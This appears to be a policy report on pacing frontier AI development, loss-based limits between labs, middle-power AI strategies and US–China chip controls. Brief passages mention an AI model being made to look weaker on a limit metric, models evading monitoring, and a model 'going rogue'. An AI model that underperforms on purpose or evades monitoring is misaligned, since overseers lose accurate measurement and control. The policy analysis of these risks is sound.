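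About a week after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought an agreement could begin with only the United States and China.

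OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that Trump briefly seemed open to a slowdown and suggested further controls on AI.

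OpenAI has briefly slowed down on its own. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost," according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). By late November it had both a new public model and a stronger unreleased one, so pausing can't have crippled it. But these were short pauses by one company to fix its own problems, so they are weak evidence of what a national slowdown would do.

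Amodei's September essay was the most detailed proposal, and has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step could start without China, so the democracies as a group would be restraining themselves unilaterally. Amodei argues that the United States would not have to give up its lead to do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to talk to China about safety while keeping the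 export controls. In the formula's terms, he would slow the leader a little and use chip controls to slow the follower.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but objects to taking direction from Anthropic, the company that is winning. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a slowdown that everyone joined could protect its position. Chinese critics raise similar objections about American companies in general. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the pause Anthropic described would need both the United States and China to take part, and treats the idea as part of the company's long-term positioning.

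Anthropic hadn't slowed down by the fall. METR's study found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). This is consistent with Amodei's view that companies need to slow down together, but it also means that two months of calls for a slower pace had led to no visible slowdown.

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump answering the September calls with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America would continue to lead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. He had agreed to an official AI dialogue with Xi days earlier. Hajdari reports that the Chinese government showed no sign in July of wanting to slow its own companies. Xi has since asked Trump for more coordination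 on AI risks.

### How a company would know when to stop

On November 22, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that AI labs agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The main measure would be *pretraining loss*, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief. In the usual units, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among 2.1.

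Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't capture what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports another example from the same paper. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

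Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could avoid using the letter Z. It would then predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit. They think the proposal would be good, but not as good as the alternatives.

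Kaplan's third worry is that the limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These limits would bind only the companies that adopted them. If Chinese labs didn't adopt them, an American company that reached a limit would have to stop while the Chinese labs continued. Checking compliance would also be hard, because each lab measures its loss on its own private code and the results aren't comparable. Kaplan wants outside evaluators inside the labs, but Beijing and Washington would both have to trust them.

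### What happened when America gave up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defense. He had no promise from the Soviet Union. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, and by 1973 the military had destroyed its stockpile.

Nixon gave up little that he needed when he renounced biological weapons. They were slow and hard to control, and America had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. He told his speechwriter William Safire, "We'll nuke 'em." His advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American program how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

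The decision seems to have helped diplomacy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years later. The Soviet Union signed it, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their program, largely through Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that claimed to do civilian drug research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the program's full size only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

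Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. They had some reason for doubt, since American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American weapons program, according to the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff. Soviet scientists had also told their leaders that the country was behind in genetics, so the Soviet program might have grown whatever Nixon did.

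The Soviet case shows that a rival can sign a treaty and cheat on a huge scale for nearly 20 years, and that restraint does little to reassure a rival that can't verify it. The Soviet program didn't depend on American weapons work, so it resembles the independent follower in the table. Chinese AI labs depend more on American ones, so an American slowdown would probably slow them at least somewhat.

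The comparison's main weakness is that a president who gave up frontier AI would give up far more than Nixon did by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon could fall back on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States. AI is worth a great deal of money, and some officials think whoever leads in it will dominate everyone else. Nixon's decision better supports giving up particular uses of AI that a country can do without, such as control over nuclear launches.

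AI development may be harder to monitor than it once seemed. It looked easier to monitor than biological weapons because training a frontier model seemed to require an enormous data center. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 29,000 of them could finish such a run in 100 days. China probably has the equivalent of two million H100s. Developing the methods takes many more chips than the final run, but inspectors who looked only for giant data centers could still miss a secret program.

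## Should a smaller country try to build leading AI?

A country with no company at the AI frontier has no lead to give up, so it has to decide whether to start. This is the position of the middle powers, which have real wealth or influence but no company to match the leading American and Chinese ones. They include Britain, France, Canada, India, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the Gulf states. Their governments have five main options, roughly from the most ambitious to the least:

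1. Build a frontier model, alone or with other countries.
2. Build a smaller national model from scratch.
3. Adapt a foreign open-weight model to local languages and needs.
4. Pay foreign companies for access to their models.
5. Stay out of development and work on rules, safety testing and mediation.

Most governments combine several of these, and many call their goal "sovereign AI." The British think tank Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interests, but accepts that complete independence is out of reach. Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, distinguishes policies that support a country's own AI from "AI nationalism," which, intentionally or not, makes it harder for other countries to produce or sell theirs.

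### What the options cost

In 2018, competing at the frontier looked affordable. That year, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth pointed out in his essay *AI Nationalism* that the leading companies' computing costs, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, were small next to a government's budget. In theory, Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could compete directly with the United States and China. Hogarth thought talent might matter more than money, since perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of research.

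The final training run is still affordable. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, takes about 70 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. In the table, each hour costs $2 to $3, a typical rental rate in 2025.

| What a country pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Final training run of 10^26 operations | $140 million to $210 million |
| One-gigawatt AI data center | $50 billion to $60 billion |
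| Final training run of a national model the size of Switzerland's Apertus | $9 million to $13 million |
| A year of $20-a-month chatbot subscriptions for 100,000 public employees | $24 million |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the data center figure to investors in August 2025. The figure for Apertus uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

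Apertus's final training run therefore cost less than a year of AI subscriptions for a large public service. But a government that builds its own model also has to pay researchers and buy chips to run it, and its employees get a weaker model.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a leading AI model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of models it released. A competitor would have to keep spending at that rate, because its models would be out of date within months. In 2018, Hogarth asked what would happen if Britain spent close to its annual defense budget of £45 billion on AI. Converted at that year's exchange rate, the money would pay for about one data center with a capacity of one gigawatt at today's prices.

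Private investment figures understate the cost of catching up. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) cites Stanford's totals for 2025, which were $286 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $4.3 billion in Canada. Tripling Canada's investment would roughly match China's total, but it would not buy an AI industry the size of China's. The total leaves out most of what the Chinese government and companies such as Alibaba spend from their own funds, and China has been building up its stock of chips and engineers for years.

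### Why a country might stay out

A country that waits can get the same AI ability for much less money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold drop is unusually large, since the average rate would give less than a 50-fold drop over the same period. At the average rate, AI work that costs a health service $13 million this year would cost $1 million next year.

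The argument for waiting until prices fall works best where a fixed level of ability is enough. A model that can summarize a patient's records well today will still do so when better models exist. A bank's defenses against hackers have to keep improving because the attackers' models improve too. Falling prices are therefore a good reason for most public services to wait, but a poor one for cybersecurity agencies and armies.

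*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. It argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on the size of this gap and on how fast the frontier moves. If the gap stays small, a country loses little by buying late. In the paper's worst case for outsiders, "Chokepoint World," progress is fast, the gap is large, and Washington has the ability and the incentive to keep the best models at home. The current gap of about three months on well-known tests suggests a small premium for ordinary work, but the gap is larger in cybersecurity.

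Most of the benefit of AI may also go to users rather than developers. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that in manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance, models close to the frontier can raise productivity substantially if companies use them widely. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that most of what AI needs to be useful, such as factories and hospitals, is outside the United States. It predicts that competition will push down AI companies' prices and leave them only a small part of the value they create. The essay recommends that middle powers secure access to frontier models rather than build them. This advice assumes that several companies will keep competing and that their governments will let them sell abroad.

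A government with no AI company to protect may find it easier to regulate AI. In November 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had an AI start-up to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. But staying out doesn't by itself give a country influence over the rules. American companies follow European law because they want to sell to 450 million people, and a country like Switzerland, with only nine million, gives them less reason to comply.

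Smaller countries can also mediate. Atlas Institute (2025) describes Singapore as a place where researchers from rival countries can meet without adding to tensions. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference that produced an agreed list of AI safety research priorities, with contributors from leading American and Chinese institutions. The list was useful but not binding. Singapore also has a national AI model, so a country doesn't have to give up AI development to be a credible host.

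Finally, another competitor could make the race worse. Hogarth expected national rivalry to bring AGI sooner, though he still wanted Britain to take part. A national lab a year behind the leaders would put very little pressure on OpenAI or DeepSeek. The objection is much stronger against a well-funded lab that several countries build together.

### The risks of relying on foreign AI

In June 2026, an American government order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models, which shows how suddenly a country can lose access. Less than two weeks earlier, Winter-Levy recounts, Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos. The order arrived on June 12 and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applied to foreign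 governments as well as companies and individuals. Stanciuc writes that, by several accounts, it was the first export control on specific AI models.

The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days. It had let a group of approved organizations use Mythos again a week earlier, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came, so few foreign customers can have relied on it. A longer ban would do far more damage if a tax office had depended on the model for two years.

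This doesn't mean every country needs a frontier model of its own. Open-weight models that a government runs on its own chips are a much cheaper backup, and they are inadequate only if the best closed models are far ahead of them. But the further ahead the closed models are, the harder it would be for a middle power to build a competitive one. Its lab would probably also depend on American-designed chips, which Washington already restricts.

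A foreign supplier can also change its prices or terms, and its profits go abroad. Hogarth quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted that countries unable to tax the AI companies would become economic dependents of the United States or China, taking welfare subsidies in return for letting those companies profit from their people. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, October 2026) reported that the British government had received a similar warning, along with a call for urgent investment in domestic firms. Falling prices reduce this danger as long as customers can choose among several suppliers.

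Countries without leading companies also lose skilled people. Geoffrey Hinton did much of the research behind modern AI at the University of Toronto, and his former student Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI in California. Sean Mullin, a former adviser to Canada's prime minister, told Forster that almost every other Western country loses talent to Silicon Valley. DeepMind's researchers stayed in London, but Britain lost control of the company when Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth estimated that DeepMind would have needed close to half a billion dollars over the next four years to pursue the same plans independently, and wondered whether Britain should buy it back.

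Hogarth also thought that strong national companies would give Britain a credible voice when governments discussed AI. He later became chair of the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests other countries' models. Anthropic lists it among the groups that spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This work lets British officials learn about the most capable systems early without the cost of building one. But the June order made no general exception for countries that had helped with testing. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI, which would make a voice among governments less valuable than it seems.

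A country that relies on foreign AI may worry about what the models do as well as who can switch them off. Schools and public offices that use a foreign model may adopt its makers' judgments about history, politics or family life. The country can fix part of this by retraining an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch.

Military dependence is harder to fix. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing wartime intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a diplomatic dispute. An army that relied on an American company's online AI service could be cut off in the same way. It could run open-weight models on its own computers instead, but these are less capable than the best closed models, especially in cybersecurity. That gap would matter most if a middle power had to defend itself against the United States or China.

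### What countries have tried so far

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model they had built from scratch, along with its training data and methods. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training. It was roughly as capable as Meta's Llama 3, which had come out about a year and a half earlier. Apertus never rivaled the leading models, but it met its developers' goal of giving researchers and regulators a model they could inspect. Building it also gave Swiss researchers practice in training a large model.

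Singapore also started from scratch, then switched to adapting foreign models. The government announced a S$70 million language-model program in December 2023, and AI Singapore trained the first small versions of its SEA-LION model itself. It built later versions by adapting Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models. The Qwen-based version, released in November 2025, ranked first among open models of its size or smaller on the program's own test of Southeast Asian languages. Singapore can adapt whichever free model suits it best, so it gets a good model for little money and can change suppliers. But it depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their weights.

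South Korea has tried to rule out this kind of dependence. In 2025 it set up a contest among Korean companies to build a national model, with government help in getting chips. In January 2026 officials eliminated the internet company Naver, one of the country's most experienced AI developers, because its entry used a component from Qwen. Insisting on homegrown parts can therefore exclude some of the developers a country most needs.

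France has backed the AI company Mistral through its public investment bank. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and the French armed forces have signed an agreement to use its models. France has kept a serious AI developer independent, which Britain failed to do with DeepMind, though American investors own part of Mistral. Mistral still hasn't caught up with the leading American and Chinese developers.

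Canada made a similar choice in October 2026, when it announced that it would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. The Toronto company builds models for businesses and governments and focuses less on consumers, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). Under the terms listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, and keep its headquarters there. The government will pay in stages and check the company's progress.

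These are sensible conditions, but the sum is small by frontier standards. At the rate planned for 2026, the four biggest American spenders will invest the equivalent of Canada's whole stake about every 16 hours. Nvidia is investing in Cohere alongside the government, and the new data centers will presumably use Nvidia's chips. Canada will get more control over where its data is and who runs its models, but it will still depend on American hardware. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Canada has also given up on comprehensive AI legislation in favor of domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues.

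Britain is spreading its money more widely. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the plan's budget at £1.1 billion. The government named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies on December 2, 2026 (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026), so it is too early for results.

The British start-up Cosine has signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a model using the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. Constantin (2026) calls it a British frontier model in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*. If Isambard-AI's 5,448 Nvidia chips worked at 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for about a year and a half. A model the size of Apertus would take about a month. Isambard-AI is therefore well suited to training a national model, but a frontier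 developer would need many times its computing power.

### Whether middle powers could do better together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some real choice. Epoch AI's estimates give this some support. They imply that about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. That is more than China has, and China is only months behind the United States. But dozens of countries share that 18%, and American cloud companies own a substantial share of it.

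Europe has pooled its resources like this before. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 because none of their aircraft makers alone could compete with Boeing, and in 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. But it had decades of government support, and airliner design changed slowly enough for a latecomer to catch up. AI changes faster, so a joint project delayed five years by disagreements over where to put its data center would be too far behind to compete.

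Governments have started with looser partnerships. Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, describes an AI alliance between the two countries. The German retail group that owns Lidl has also invested in Cohere. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts want Canada and the European Union to adopt a "Middle Power Charter" on defending their independence and cooperating on essential technologies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organize such cooperation. These plans cost much less than a joint frontier lab, but a charter can't replace a supplier that cuts a country off.

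Another approach is to control something the leaders need. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* advises each country to find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build its economic and foreign policy around that bottleneck. The clearest example is the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. The Gulf states can offer cheap energy, and Canada and Finland have cool climates that reduce the power their data centers need, as Chatham House notes. The Carnegie paper finds this kind of leverage valuable in almost every future it considers, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

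Cristina Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) argues that much of this advice would make Europe more dependent. Leicht has argued that European industry has the data and expertise to make AI useful but needs American frontier models. Caffarra replies that tying Europe's industry to American labs would deepen the labs' hold on it. The objection is strongest where a country offers something it can't take back. ASML can withhold its next machine, but a country that has given an American company land, power and tax breaks for a data center has already given up most of its bargaining power.

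A middle power could also, as Chatham House describes, commit fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a summary of a paper on how a race to superintelligence might go, calls this the "Vassal's Wager." The wager succeeds only if the country picks the superpower that builds superintelligence first, and that superpower keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the smaller country would have no defense against an ally with superintelligence.

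The paper's reasoning depends on AI taking over most AI research, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. In that case, middle powers have little chance of competing, and none acting alone could pressure a superpower to stop. If progress levels off first, the paper accepts that the outcome is much harder to predict, and an alliance with a superpower would look more like those many countries already have.

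The same research group has proposed that middle powers agree not to build superintelligence and use their combined economic weight to press the United States and China to join them. They could slow both countries, because almost every advanced AI system depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Japanese materials and South Korean memory chips, and replacing any of these would take years. But the United States could retaliate. The Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in California, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support. Their companies would also lose some of their biggest customers. These governments would probably try this only if they feared superintelligence more than losing American protection.

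## How belief in a race has changed national decisions

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason the United States started the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German research stayed small. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but the work went on, and in 1945 the United States used the bombs against Japan.

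After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of spy-plane photographs that he kept secret. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of these missiles, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders now knew that Washington could see how far behind they were. They put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade.

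The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what people outside Germany could know. The belief in a missile gap had a weaker basis, and the Air Force and Kennedy's party both had something to gain from it. In both cases the weapons program outlasted the belief that had justified it.

### From a signal to a policy

A belief about a rival usually becomes policy in about five steps:

1. The rival does something visible, such as launching a satellite or publishing a plan.
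2. Officials decide what this means, often with advice from companies or armed services that would gain from one answer.
3. Somebody argues that waiting would be costly or impossible to reverse.
4. The government acts.
5. The rival reacts to what the government did, and the reaction becomes the next signal.

In AI, the first big signal was China's July 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American defense circles and technology companies responded to it. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored magazine article that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history." In the same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One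 official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI raised its billions from Microsoft instead, so an urgent claim doesn't always lead to a government decision.

The fifth step can turn a mistake into an arms race. In a security dilemma, each side's precautions look like threats to the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition because the same Nvidia chip can translate documents, find flaws in a bank's software or help design a missile, and nobody can tell which by looking at the data center. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Satellites ended the missile gap by photographing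 launch sites, but they can't show what an AI model is able to do.

The security dilemma explains a rivalry only when both sides mainly want to be safe. If one government wants to dominate the other, its rival is right to be afraid and would be making a mistake by holding back to reassure it.

### The chip controls

The clearest evidence that a wish to stay ahead influenced a decision about AI is a speech given three weeks before the export controls of October 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had to revisit its old premise of keeping a "relative" advantage in certain technologies, under which it had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible," a passage quoted in CSIS's *Seismic Shift*.

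The export controls may instead have been ordinary military precautions. The Commerce Department cited military uses of chips and supercomputers, and it had already blacklisted Chinese supercomputing centers over their work on weapons. Military concerns explain less well why the rules covered every buyer in China, although officials argued that they couldn't stop civilian companies from passing chips on to the army. Belief in a race and military concerns probably both mattered.

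There is less evidence that fear of losing a race to AGI drove the first controls, which came out a month before ChatGPT. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces them to a few officials who had worked at the same think tank and White House office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. The AGI explanation fits the later Biden years better. In January 2025, Axios reported that Biden's top officials had privately described every move as a way to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch."

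The US government tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover less powerful chips, after Nvidia designed products to fit under the old limits. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Washington first blocked the chips, then the machines and software for making them, and finally the parts for building those machines.

President Trump's government has tightened and loosened the controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it let them resume that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, also in return for a payment (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

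Belief in a race can support either selling chips to China or withholding them, so it doesn't explain by itself why the US government chose to sell. Phenomenal World (2025) points to American technology companies, which had profited as much as they could from the controls and wanted foreign markets. Trump also wanted to keep a trade truce with Beijing.

Many in Congress drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In January 2026, a House committee approved, with support from both parties, a bill that would treat chip sales much like arms sales. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* explains that each chamber would get 30 days to review and possibly block a license. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over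 AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

The November 2026 rule was a response to companies renting chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center anywhere needs a license for advanced American chips if it uses them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Sellers also need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

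The rivalry explains why officials wanted this rule but not why they issued it in November. Chinese companies had rented American chips for years, and the House had already passed a bill against the practice. The new factor was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused the Commerce Department of acting late, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The rule's announcement seems to reflect this quarrel. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which is part of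 Lutnick's department, noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

### What the controls did, and how China responded

US export controls on chips have almost certainly kept a lot of computing power out of China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smugglers would hardly have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips if buyers could have got enough legally. But China's small share of the world's AI compute doesn't reflect the controls alone, because Beijing has also discouraged some legal purchases.

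The effect on Chinese models is harder to judge. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how restrictions raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China while developers turned to better software, models that needed less computing, and chips that met the export rules. Phenomenal World considers the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Although a shortage gives engineers a reason to be efficient, an efficient lab would do even better with plenty of chips, so the controls have probably slowed Chinese labs overall. Those labs have still stayed within months of American ones.

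Chinese officials responded in 2022 by accusing Washington of trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses," as Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) records. In 2023, Beijing barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron and began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In July 2025, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips might contain a way to track or disable them, which Nvidia denied. UTS (2025), an Australian university, expected the accusation to help Beijing push buyers toward Chinese chips whether or not it was true.

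China's national chip fund is a rough measure of how much the 2022 US export controls changed. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (47% more than the first round), and 344 billion in 2024 (69% more than the second). The fund grew somewhat faster after the controls than before. Some of the 2024 increase would presumably have happened without them, since AI had made chips more valuable to everyone.

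Close timing can also wrongly suggest that one country was responding to the other. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced a plan for a trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry, within days of the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion American data center project. A bank could hardly have prepared such a plan in a few days, so it was probably not a response to Stargate.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect," in which harsher American measures lead China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. China's restrictions on metals fit this account, because they gave Washington a new reason to worry about depending on China, much as the chip controls had made Beijing worry about depending on the United States.

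### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

DeepSeek's R1 can't have caused the decision to revoke Biden's order. The Republican Party had promised six months earlier to revoke it, before most people in Washington had heard of DeepSeek. The comparison with China was also misleading, because Biden's order mainly required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, while Chinese regulators review models before the public can use them.

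The shock of DeepSeek's R1 model had more influence on what people asked the government to do next. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for its coming AI action plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times, according to the publication Transformer, and cited the rivalry to support faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. Anthropic and others used R1 to argue for tighter chip controls. DeepSeek may also have contributed to the halt in H20 chip sales to China that April, though officials had already considered restricting the chip under Biden.

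### California's safety bill and the fight over state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophes. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

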